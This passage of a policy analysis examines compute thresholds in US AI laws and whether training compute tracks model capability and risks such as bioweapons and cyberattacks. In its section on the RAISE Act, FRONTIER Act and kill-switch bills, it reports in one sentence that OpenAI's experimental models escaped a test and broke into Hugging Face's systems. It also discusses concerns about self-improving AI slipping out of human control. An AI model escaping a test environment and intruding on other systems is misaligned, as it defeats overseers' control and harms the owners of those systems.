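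This definition makes the compute threshold, which was meant to show where to look for danger, part of what counts as a catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped someone make a nerve agent, the result might be a catastrophe, but it would not be a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 because the model falls below the threshold for a frontier model. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

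### New York, Illinois and Michigan

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a structure close to SB 1047's. Unlike any California text, it also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the original was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the general threshold. The drafters had recognised that a developer could pass on a frontier model's abilities without repeating its training.

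Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended act follows SB 53 closely. It replaces the $100 million cost test with California's $500 million revenue test and lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Companies had been pressing for one set of rules across the country, and California already had a law. That explains the switch from spending to revenue, which was not a response to new information about the danger of AI models.

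Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the three states' laws together because they all rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, traces the New York and Illinois frameworks to SB 53, which it presents mainly as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. On that view, the threshold only has to identify the companies with the most to disclose, which is easier than identifying dangerous models.

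Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in June 2025, names much the same dangers without using a compute threshold. It instead covers any developer that spends at least $100 million a year on computing power for its models.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold gradually reaches smaller firms, because reaching 10^26 operations costs less. A fixed $100 million spending test keeps covering firms of roughly the same size but exempts larger and larger models, because the same money buys more operations each year. A legislature that mainly wants to spare small companies should prefer Michigan's spending test. One that believes danger begins at a certain amount of compute should prefer California's compute threshold, though California's legislators never gave evidence for that belief.

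### Congress drops the number and takes it back

In June 2026 members of Congress circulated a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered developers based on revenue alone. Critics soon pointed out that a well-funded laboratory with no customers could train the most powerful model in the world and have no obligations under the bill. The obvious example was Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which investors had valued at $32 billion although it had no product on sale.

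On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They restored the compute threshold as the test for coverage and used revenue and spending to decide who had heavier duties.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
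| Large | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; public registration |
| Very large | $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A company would enter the first tier on the day it crossed the threshold, not at the end of a financial year. About five companies would reach the top tier.

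This episode is evidence against a simple garbage-can story. Drafters tried a law without the compute threshold, critics showed which companies it would miss, and the next version used compute to cover companies that a revenue test could not. But this argument supports only some measure of training scale, not 10^26 in particular. A spending test with no revenue condition would also have caught Safe Superintelligence. The drafters kept the 2023 figure, although if training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, the largest runs would have reached almost ten times that figure by July 2026.

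The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. They could keep the rules focused on a few leading companies as training runs grow, but they could not lower the threshold to cover smaller models if better algorithms made them dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted a threshold that fell over time for that reason. The bill favours one of the two reasons for changing the number before anyone has shown which matters more.

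The threshold has a stronger consequence in this bill than in any state law. If the Commerce Secretary found in writing that a catastrophic risk was imminent, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days at first and 90 days in a final order. The bill sets the level of harm at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as California does. The Secretary would need evidence of danger beyond the fact that a model had crossed 10^26, so the threshold would work much like the initial filter Heim and Koessler had defended. However, only the outside organisations assessing the top five or so companies would have to alert the Secretary to such a risk, so a smaller laboratory above the threshold could be dangerous without anyone having a duty to report it.

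The July version of Trahan's bill would have overridden state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The shared definition made this easier to propose, because most of the companies would face familiar tests under a new regulator. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's updated bill in November set a federal floor instead and added a new category of catastrophic risk, from AI systems that improve themselves.

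Other members of Congress based their proposals on particular dangers. On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026). Days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna planned to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, with criminal penalties for violations.

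### Anthropic's lower line

Anthropic had supported SB 53. Its own 2026 draft for a frontier-AI law set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure and the same as the EU's. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that such a law would apply to startups.

His objection has some merit if we consider only cost. A training run of 10^25 operations costs between about $10 million and a few tens of millions, which a well-funded startup can raise, and the startup could rent the chips. More firms can do this each year as computing gets cheaper. But legislators can keep a low compute threshold from burdening startups by adding a revenue test, as California did, so that small firms have to publish only a short report or do nothing at all. The requirements for startups matter more here than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

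Both sides had something at stake. Anthropic trains models large enough to be covered at either level, so a lower threshold would add duties for smaller rivals but few for Anthropic. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose business depends on startups. Neither interest determines where the threshold should be. The argument was about which companies should bear the burden of regulation, and a threshold chosen on that basis may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

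### California turns to self-improving AI

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. One was the ability to shut down a dangerous model, which SB 1047 had required and SB 53 had left out.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Office of the Governor of California says they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and use, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, described them as an expert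 panel's plan to reduce catastrophic risks. If legislators apply the baseline standards to every developer, they will come closer to answering Newsom's 2024 objection than SB 53 did, since a company could no longer avoid regulation by training smaller models.

The recommendations also propose giving officials the power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own, more capable successors. The worry is that each generation of models could speed up work on the next until people no longer understood or controlled the process. Hashim and colleagues linked the new alarm to a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work. "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," the expert group wrote in its report, as quoted by AI Special Session, a campaign for a cap. Officials would hold the power in reserve until automated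 research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaigners argue that by then it may be too late.

Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. State senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta already presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Becker's office called it "pacing" legislation in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*.

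CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) described the same bill as "speed limits". Two of the bill's sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, had also sponsored SB 53. They are policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's terms, and they had returned to the same legislature with a new problem and another rule based on compute.

Accounts of the bill differ on when its limits would apply. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) describes a cap on the share of computing power that the largest laboratories could devote to self-improvement, and a waiting period before they could use a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026), published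 a day later, reports that officials could impose limits only after finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. It adds that they could also make companies reserve a percentage of their compute for reducing risks.

According to both accounts, developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their compute. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that includes a separate bill from state senator Jerry McNerney proposing a moratorium on self-improving AI.

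### A share of compute is a different measure

A training-compute threshold applies to one model, whereas a cap on a share applies to a whole company over a period of time:

share = compute used for self-improvement ÷ all compute the company used in that period

A laboratory running 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation completes about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in a 30-day month. If the state set the cap at 10%, an illustrative figure, the laboratory could use about 10^25 operations a month for self-improvement. With a million chips, it could use about 10^26. Because the cap limits a share of a company's computing power rather than the total, a larger company may do more self-improvement work. A company could also double its allowance by doubling its fleet, even if all the new chips served ordinary customers.

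The cap would cover work that a training threshold misses. Automated research may consist of thousands of small experiments rather than one long training run. A thousand experiments of 10^22 operations each add up to 10^25, but each is only a ten-thousandth of California's threshold. Running finished models as agents that write code and plan experiments also uses compute, which a training threshold does not count.

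A share is easier to measure in one respect, because regulators could compare hours of chip time instead of operations and would not need to know whether a company used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. But they would need to know what each chip was doing, which is the problem Shavit designed his inspections to solve. Without such checks, a company could label an experiment as safety work or product development. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, and *Fortune* reported the next year that the team had never received it. Under Becker's bill, independent evaluators would verify the monthly reports.

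Whether a laboratory stayed under a 10% cap on compute for self-improvement would depend mostly on how self-improvement is defined. Suppose AI agents write the code for a training run, choose its settings and launch it, using 1% of the laboratory's compute for the month, and the run itself uses 50%. The laboratory is far below the cap if only the agents' work counts, but at about five times the cap if the run counts too.

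## Does training compute track what a model can do?

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with more compute can do more. Good evidence supports this for models of the same generation built in similar ways. But since Biden signed his order in October 2023, developers have also found ways to make models far more capable without much larger training runs, so a model trained with the same number of operations can do more each year.

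### Scaling laws

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes. They score each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises:

loss = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and researchers fit A and α to their results. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model could not always guess the next word. The formula implies that every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above L₀. If the first tenfold increase removed a quarter of it, the second would leave about 56% of the original amount. More compute therefore always lowers the loss, but each further reduction by the same fraction takes ten times as much compute.

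Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained language models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and recorded the lowest loss they could reach at each level of compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve of this form to the remaining loss. Their largest runs took about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, so their experiments alone cannot show that the curve holds at the threshold.

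A scaling law also holds only for a fixed training recipe. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and other researchers at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling law in 2020 and advised developers to use extra compute mainly for larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the number of parameters and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the earlier mistake partly to the small models used in the 2020 tests. They estimate that DeepMind's correction made training up to ten times more efficient across much of the range developers now use. Two companies could therefore use the same compute and get noticeably different models.

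### Evidence across models

Loss does not directly show what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, set so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. They did not use training compute to build the scale, yet capability rose in a straight line with its logarithm:

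capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the same scale, so by this estimate, ten times the compute with an unchanged recipe provides a little over a third of that improvement.

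Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new models appear. The Llama models show the pattern clearly, although these older models' scores can be off by five points or more.

| Model family | Score of the smallest model | Score of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 96 (7 billion parameters) | 110 (65 billion) |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 98 (7 billion) | 114 (70 billion) |
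| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 115 (8 billion) | 129 (405 billion) |

Comparing models from different companies is harder because it requires estimates of each one's training compute. Epoch AI's database is the main public source of these estimates. Its figures are fairly reliable for open models, whose developers often publish parameter and token counts, but much less so for closed ones. Epoch AI partly inferred the compute for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from the model's performance, so that estimate cannot be used to test whether compute predicts performance.

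Some differences in compute are still too large to be explained by poor estimates. Grok 3, trained with more than 10^26 operations, scores 139 on the index. A March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 scores 137, and the original model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, by the short formula. The two scores are within each other's margin of error, though xAI used at least thirty times as much compute.

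### The same ability for less compute

As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The most widely quoted estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement each year.

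At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to produce in October 2023 would need far less three years later:

10^26 ÷ 3³ = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 4 × 10^24

A developer who needed 29,000 H100 chips for a hundred days in 2023 would need about 1,100 for the same result in 2026. That smaller training run would be below both the American threshold and the EU's 10^25. The compute needed would have fallen below the EU's figure in late 2025, after about two years and one month. Hardware also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together, lower compute needs and cheaper hardware would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.7 million.

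A comparison of two real models gives a similar rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later in December 2024, scored 133 with about a sixth of the compute. That is an efficiency gain of at least 2.8 times a year.

Other estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. Ho and colleagues found a central value of six, but the three Llama generations implied values from one to fifty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year once training after the first run is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. The table applies some of these rates to the same starting point.

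| Yearly gain | Source | Compute needed in October 2026 | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2.23× | Epoch AI's reading of Gundlach and colleagues | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 3× | Epoch AI's 231-model study | 4 × 10^24 | No |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 | No |

All of these rates put the 2023 ability below the American threshold, and only the slowest leaves it above the European one.

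Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to be careful about assuming that algorithms will keep improving at past rates. An earlier estimate held that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team tested many of the individual improvements on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help more at larger scales. These were the move to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and DeepMind's correction to the scaling law. The two changes made up 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct. The leading companies had made both before October 2023, so they could not repeat those gains. However, the team extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude. It also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's essay suggests account for much of the recent progress.

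Catching up with an existing model may take even less compute than these averages suggest. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the yearly reduction in compute as high as sixtyfold. A commenter objected that the result depended on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. This is a fair criticism of the average, but it also means that an inefficient developer's model can be above the threshold while a competitor's equally capable model is below it.

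The same amount of compute can also produce a more capable model over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data raise the capability of a model trained with a fixed amount of compute by about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Over three years that is 0.9 units, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A developer that trained a model with 10^26 operations in late 2026 could therefore expect it to be much more capable than one trained with the same compute when Biden signed his order.

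### Training after the first run

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. Since September 2024 they have used it to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 make it possible to separate the two stages. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and proposed that companies use it as a shared measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Kaplan, who now holds the same position at Anthropic, replied two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news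 report, lists some of his figures, which use a capability index similar to Epoch AI's:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal pre-training results, but their final scores were 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training result of the four and still scored below both reasoning models. The pattern is the same but smaller for Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

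The extra training took little compute at first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had usually used about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything afterwards. The new methods let them cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and GPT-4.5 scores 138.

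Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but the resulting models were often not the best ones.

Reinforcement learning could not keep using so little compute. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers were increasing this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, further increases would raise total compute nearly as much as a larger pre-training run would. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. The growth in reinforcement learning compute would count toward the EU and California thresholds,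 but not toward a threshold based only on pre-training, the kind Heim and Koessler recommended.

Pre-training has also begun to improve quickly again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that steady gains resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, by 0.156 a year, up from 0.022. The exact rate is uncertain because OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own codebase. Pachocki gave no compute totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs rather than better methods.

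### Computation during use

A reasoning model can also do better, with no change in its training compute, when it has more time to work on a problem. Its developer or user can let it write a longer chain of reasoning, or have it try several approaches and choose the best.

OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer, give a rough idea of how much the extra computation helps. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores 159 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 162, though each score is within the other's margin of error. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a three-point gain equals about two and a half months of progress. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro was only 0.3 points.

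This understates how much use-time computation contributes, because GPT-5.5 already reasons at length before it answers. The larger gain came when developers first taught models to reason, and it is difficult to separate the effect of that training from the effect of the longer answers it made possible. According to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's essay, early reasoning models matched earlier models on certain science and mathematics benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of faster progress in three, apparently because of reasoning models.

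Writing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters uses about 2.2 × 10^15 operations to write 30,000 tokens. It would have to write about 1.5 billion such answers to use as much compute as its pre-training did. A user can therefore get a much better answer with an amount of compute that is negligible compared with the legal thresholds.

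### Distillation

Distillation can pass on many of a strong model's abilities for far less compute. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, though this result is from 2019 and applies to a small language model.

Developers rarely disclose which of their current models they distilled, so the effect of distillation at the frontier is hard to measure. OpenAI's smaller models hint at how large it could be. GPT-5.4 Mini, released in March 2026, scores 149 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as the full GPT-5 from seven months earlier. OpenAI may have achieved this partly by distillation and partly by other improvements.

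Distillation requires someone to train a stronger model first, and it doesn't let a developer go beyond that model's abilities. A compute threshold can therefore still catch the stronger model, but it will often miss the distilled one because the European Commission does not count the compute used to train a parent model.

The effects of algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation overlap. Some estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include part of the gain from post-training, and a distilled model looks unusually efficient if you ignore the compute used to train its parent model. Multiplying the separate figures would therefore overstate how much the link between compute and capability has weakened.

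### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling law, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports him as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably less. The models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, adds that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

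McCandlish gave no total for any model, but his statement allows a rough calculation. The lowest-scoring of the seven Claude models that Epoch AI lists for January to July 2026 has 152 points, 26 more than GPT-4. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute. At the average rate Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models, five times the compute adds about six points. Better algorithms, data and later training must account for most of the remaining 20 points.

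The disclosure also showed how wrong outside estimates can be. Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer who publishes estimates of large training runs, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but in a reply to backslashN he considered a figure about a quarter of that. He still thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded 10^26, which is consistent with McCandlish's word "most".

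McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems took over more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much. He therefore wanted regulation to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

McCandlish's statement supports Anthropic's proposal to lower the American threshold to 10^25, so the company had a reason to publicise it, though he acknowledged that it also gave competitors useful information. He said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The proposal would also cover Claude models that the current threshold leaves out, which weakens the suspicion that it would mainly burden smaller rivals.

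No comparable figure is available from OpenAI or Google. Pachocki's loss data are the closest equivalent from OpenAI, but they do not show how much compute each model took. Companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Developers of open models such as Apertus disclose more, but their models are rarely the most capable of their time.

### What the early critics got right

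Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research group, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere summarised her argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Her argument includes several claims that can be tested against later evidence.

Hooker was right that compute would become a less reliable guide as developers improved models after pre-training. Cohere's summary listed fine-tuning, distillation, chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use among the methods they could use. Cohere also expected more and more models well below a threshold to outperform models above it. That has happened. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the American threshold and Grok 3 above it, but Claude scored about three points higher. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that such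 cases are now common.

Cohere was only partly right that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds. No released model is known to have passed 10^26 operations by July 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already used twice the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The summary's broader suggestion that more compute often fails to produce a better model has held up less well. Cohere supported it with examples of small models that outperformed larger ones. Such comparisons can mislead because a small model may train on much more text. Llama 3.1 8B scores slightly higher than Llama 2 70B with about a ninth as many parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for the larger model. The short formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for the smaller model and 8.4 × 10^23 for the larger one, so the two models had similar training compute as well as similar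 scores.

Another early critic expected companies to use less compute for ordinary business reasons. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, contrasted compute thresholds with American banking rules, which become stricter as a bank's capital grows. Banks generally want to grow, whereas compute is an expense that AI developers try to reduce even without regulation. Anthropic's experience fits this account, since a company saves money if it can build a leading model with less than 10^26 operations.

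The same article predicted that a threshold fixed at 10^26 would eventually cover much of the AI industry as computing became cheaper. By the end of 2026 this had not happened. More companies could afford to train a model with that much compute, but because methods had improved, even one of the leading developers often did not need to.

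## Does training compute track the risks the laws name?

A compute threshold could pick out the most capable models and still be a poor guide to danger, because some harms take very little capability and others depend mostly on a model's safeguards, the data its developer used, or what the company connects it to. Drafters of these thresholds have cited biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, disinformation, discrimination, and the wish to keep technology from China. Training compute is a good guide to only some of these concerns.

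### Biological weapons

AI could help someone make a biological weapon in two different ways. A general chatbot could explain published science to a novice and help them when an experiment fails. A specialised biology model, which takes in and produces sequences of DNA or protein, could help a skilled scientist design something new, but a novice could do little with its output. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10^26 for other models.

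The best-known test of general models is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and saw only questions in their own specialities, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts. Epoch AI's estimates put o3's training compute below the American threshold, though probably above the European one.

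A high score on such a test does not show that a model could help a novice complete the work itself, which also takes manual skill, equipment and materials. Even so, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers adding safeguards in 2025 for this reason.

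The companies reached these decisions by testing what their models could do. How much compute they used to train those models is less certain. Vladimir Nesov's estimates for the Opus 4 models range from about 7.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 operations. If the lower figure is right, the first model for which Anthropic thought these protections necessary was below the American threshold. Compute is still some guide to this danger, because larger general models tend to know more biology, but the threshold was probably too high to cover the first models that worried their developers.

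Specialised biology models are much smaller. The table compares five of them with the 10^23 threshold. The Evo 2 figures come from the short formula, the ESM3 figure is the developer's own total, and the rest are Epoch AI estimates.

| Model | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein sequences and structures | 3 × 10^21 | 0.03 |
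| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | DNA from many forms of life | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 (2024) | Protein sequences, structures and functions | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2, larger version (2025) | DNA from many forms of life | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, led the development of Evo 2. The larger version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter of DNA. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimate of about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.008 × 10^23, almost exactly the threshold. Researchers worked out this formula for language models, which have a different internal design from Evo 2, so the smaller version's true total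 could be on either side of the threshold.

None of these models used close to 10^26 operations in training. The larger Evo 2 model used about a forty-fifth of that. The California and New York laws left out the biological threshold, so they cover no known specialised biology model.

Compute is also a weak guide to which biology models are dangerous. In 2025 the research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading biological AI tools and placed 13 in their highest category of concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that eight of those 13 are fully open, so anyone can download them. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

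Some of the most useful tools in the field are very small. ProteinMPNN, which biologists use to design proteins that fold into a chosen shape, has about 1.7 million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-3. It was trained on the three-dimensional structures of proteins, so a lawyer could dispute whether its training data count as "biological sequence data".

A biology model's training data matters more to its risk than the amount of compute used to train it. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and found that the model performed poorly on such viruses. A developer could train a much smaller model on those genomes. It would fall below the threshold of 10^23 operations, while Evo 2 used 22 times that amount. A compute threshold in this field therefore mostly identifies well-funded laboratories, which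 are also the most likely to think about safety before they publish.

### Cyberattacks

General capability matters more for cyberattacks than for biological design, because a model that writes good code is also good at finding mistakes in it. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators on 10 August 2026 that two years earlier the company's models had scored close to zero on its cybersecurity tests (*Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, a hearing transcript from the non-profit news organisation CalMatters). In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Guru attributed the change to powerful hardware and to training aimed at programming.

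Training compute therefore tracks this risk only partly. The strongest models find the hardest flaws, and Nesov still thinks that Mythos exceeded 10^26 operations. But Guru also told the legislators that defenders can get most of the benefit without the most powerful model. California's security centre had found 40 vulnerabilities in a short time with Anthropic's standard models, and an attacker could use a similar model on the same software. She added that attackers now split their work, giving simpler tasks to weaker models that anyone can download and harder ones to a frontier model. A legal test that considers each model separately cannot measure what several can do together.

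Safeguards can make two equally capable models very different in practice. A company that keeps its weights private can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, users can remove the protections. Gleason, a programme leader at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the same hearing that Hugging Face had run into this difference while investigating a break-in. Safeguards stopped closed frontier models from processing the attack data, so the investigators used a weaker open Chinese model with fewer restrictions.

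The damage also depends on the target. Guru described intrusions into roughly 30 Minnesota water systems in one night in July, and she knew of no use of AI in them. The attackers reached equipment that operators had connected directly to the internet, in systems that lacked basic protections such as passwords and firewalls. Gleason linked attacks on water systems to an industry report in which the attackers had used frontier models for planning. The two accounts differ on how much AI contributed, but poor protection made the intrusions easier whether or not the attackers used AI.

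### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

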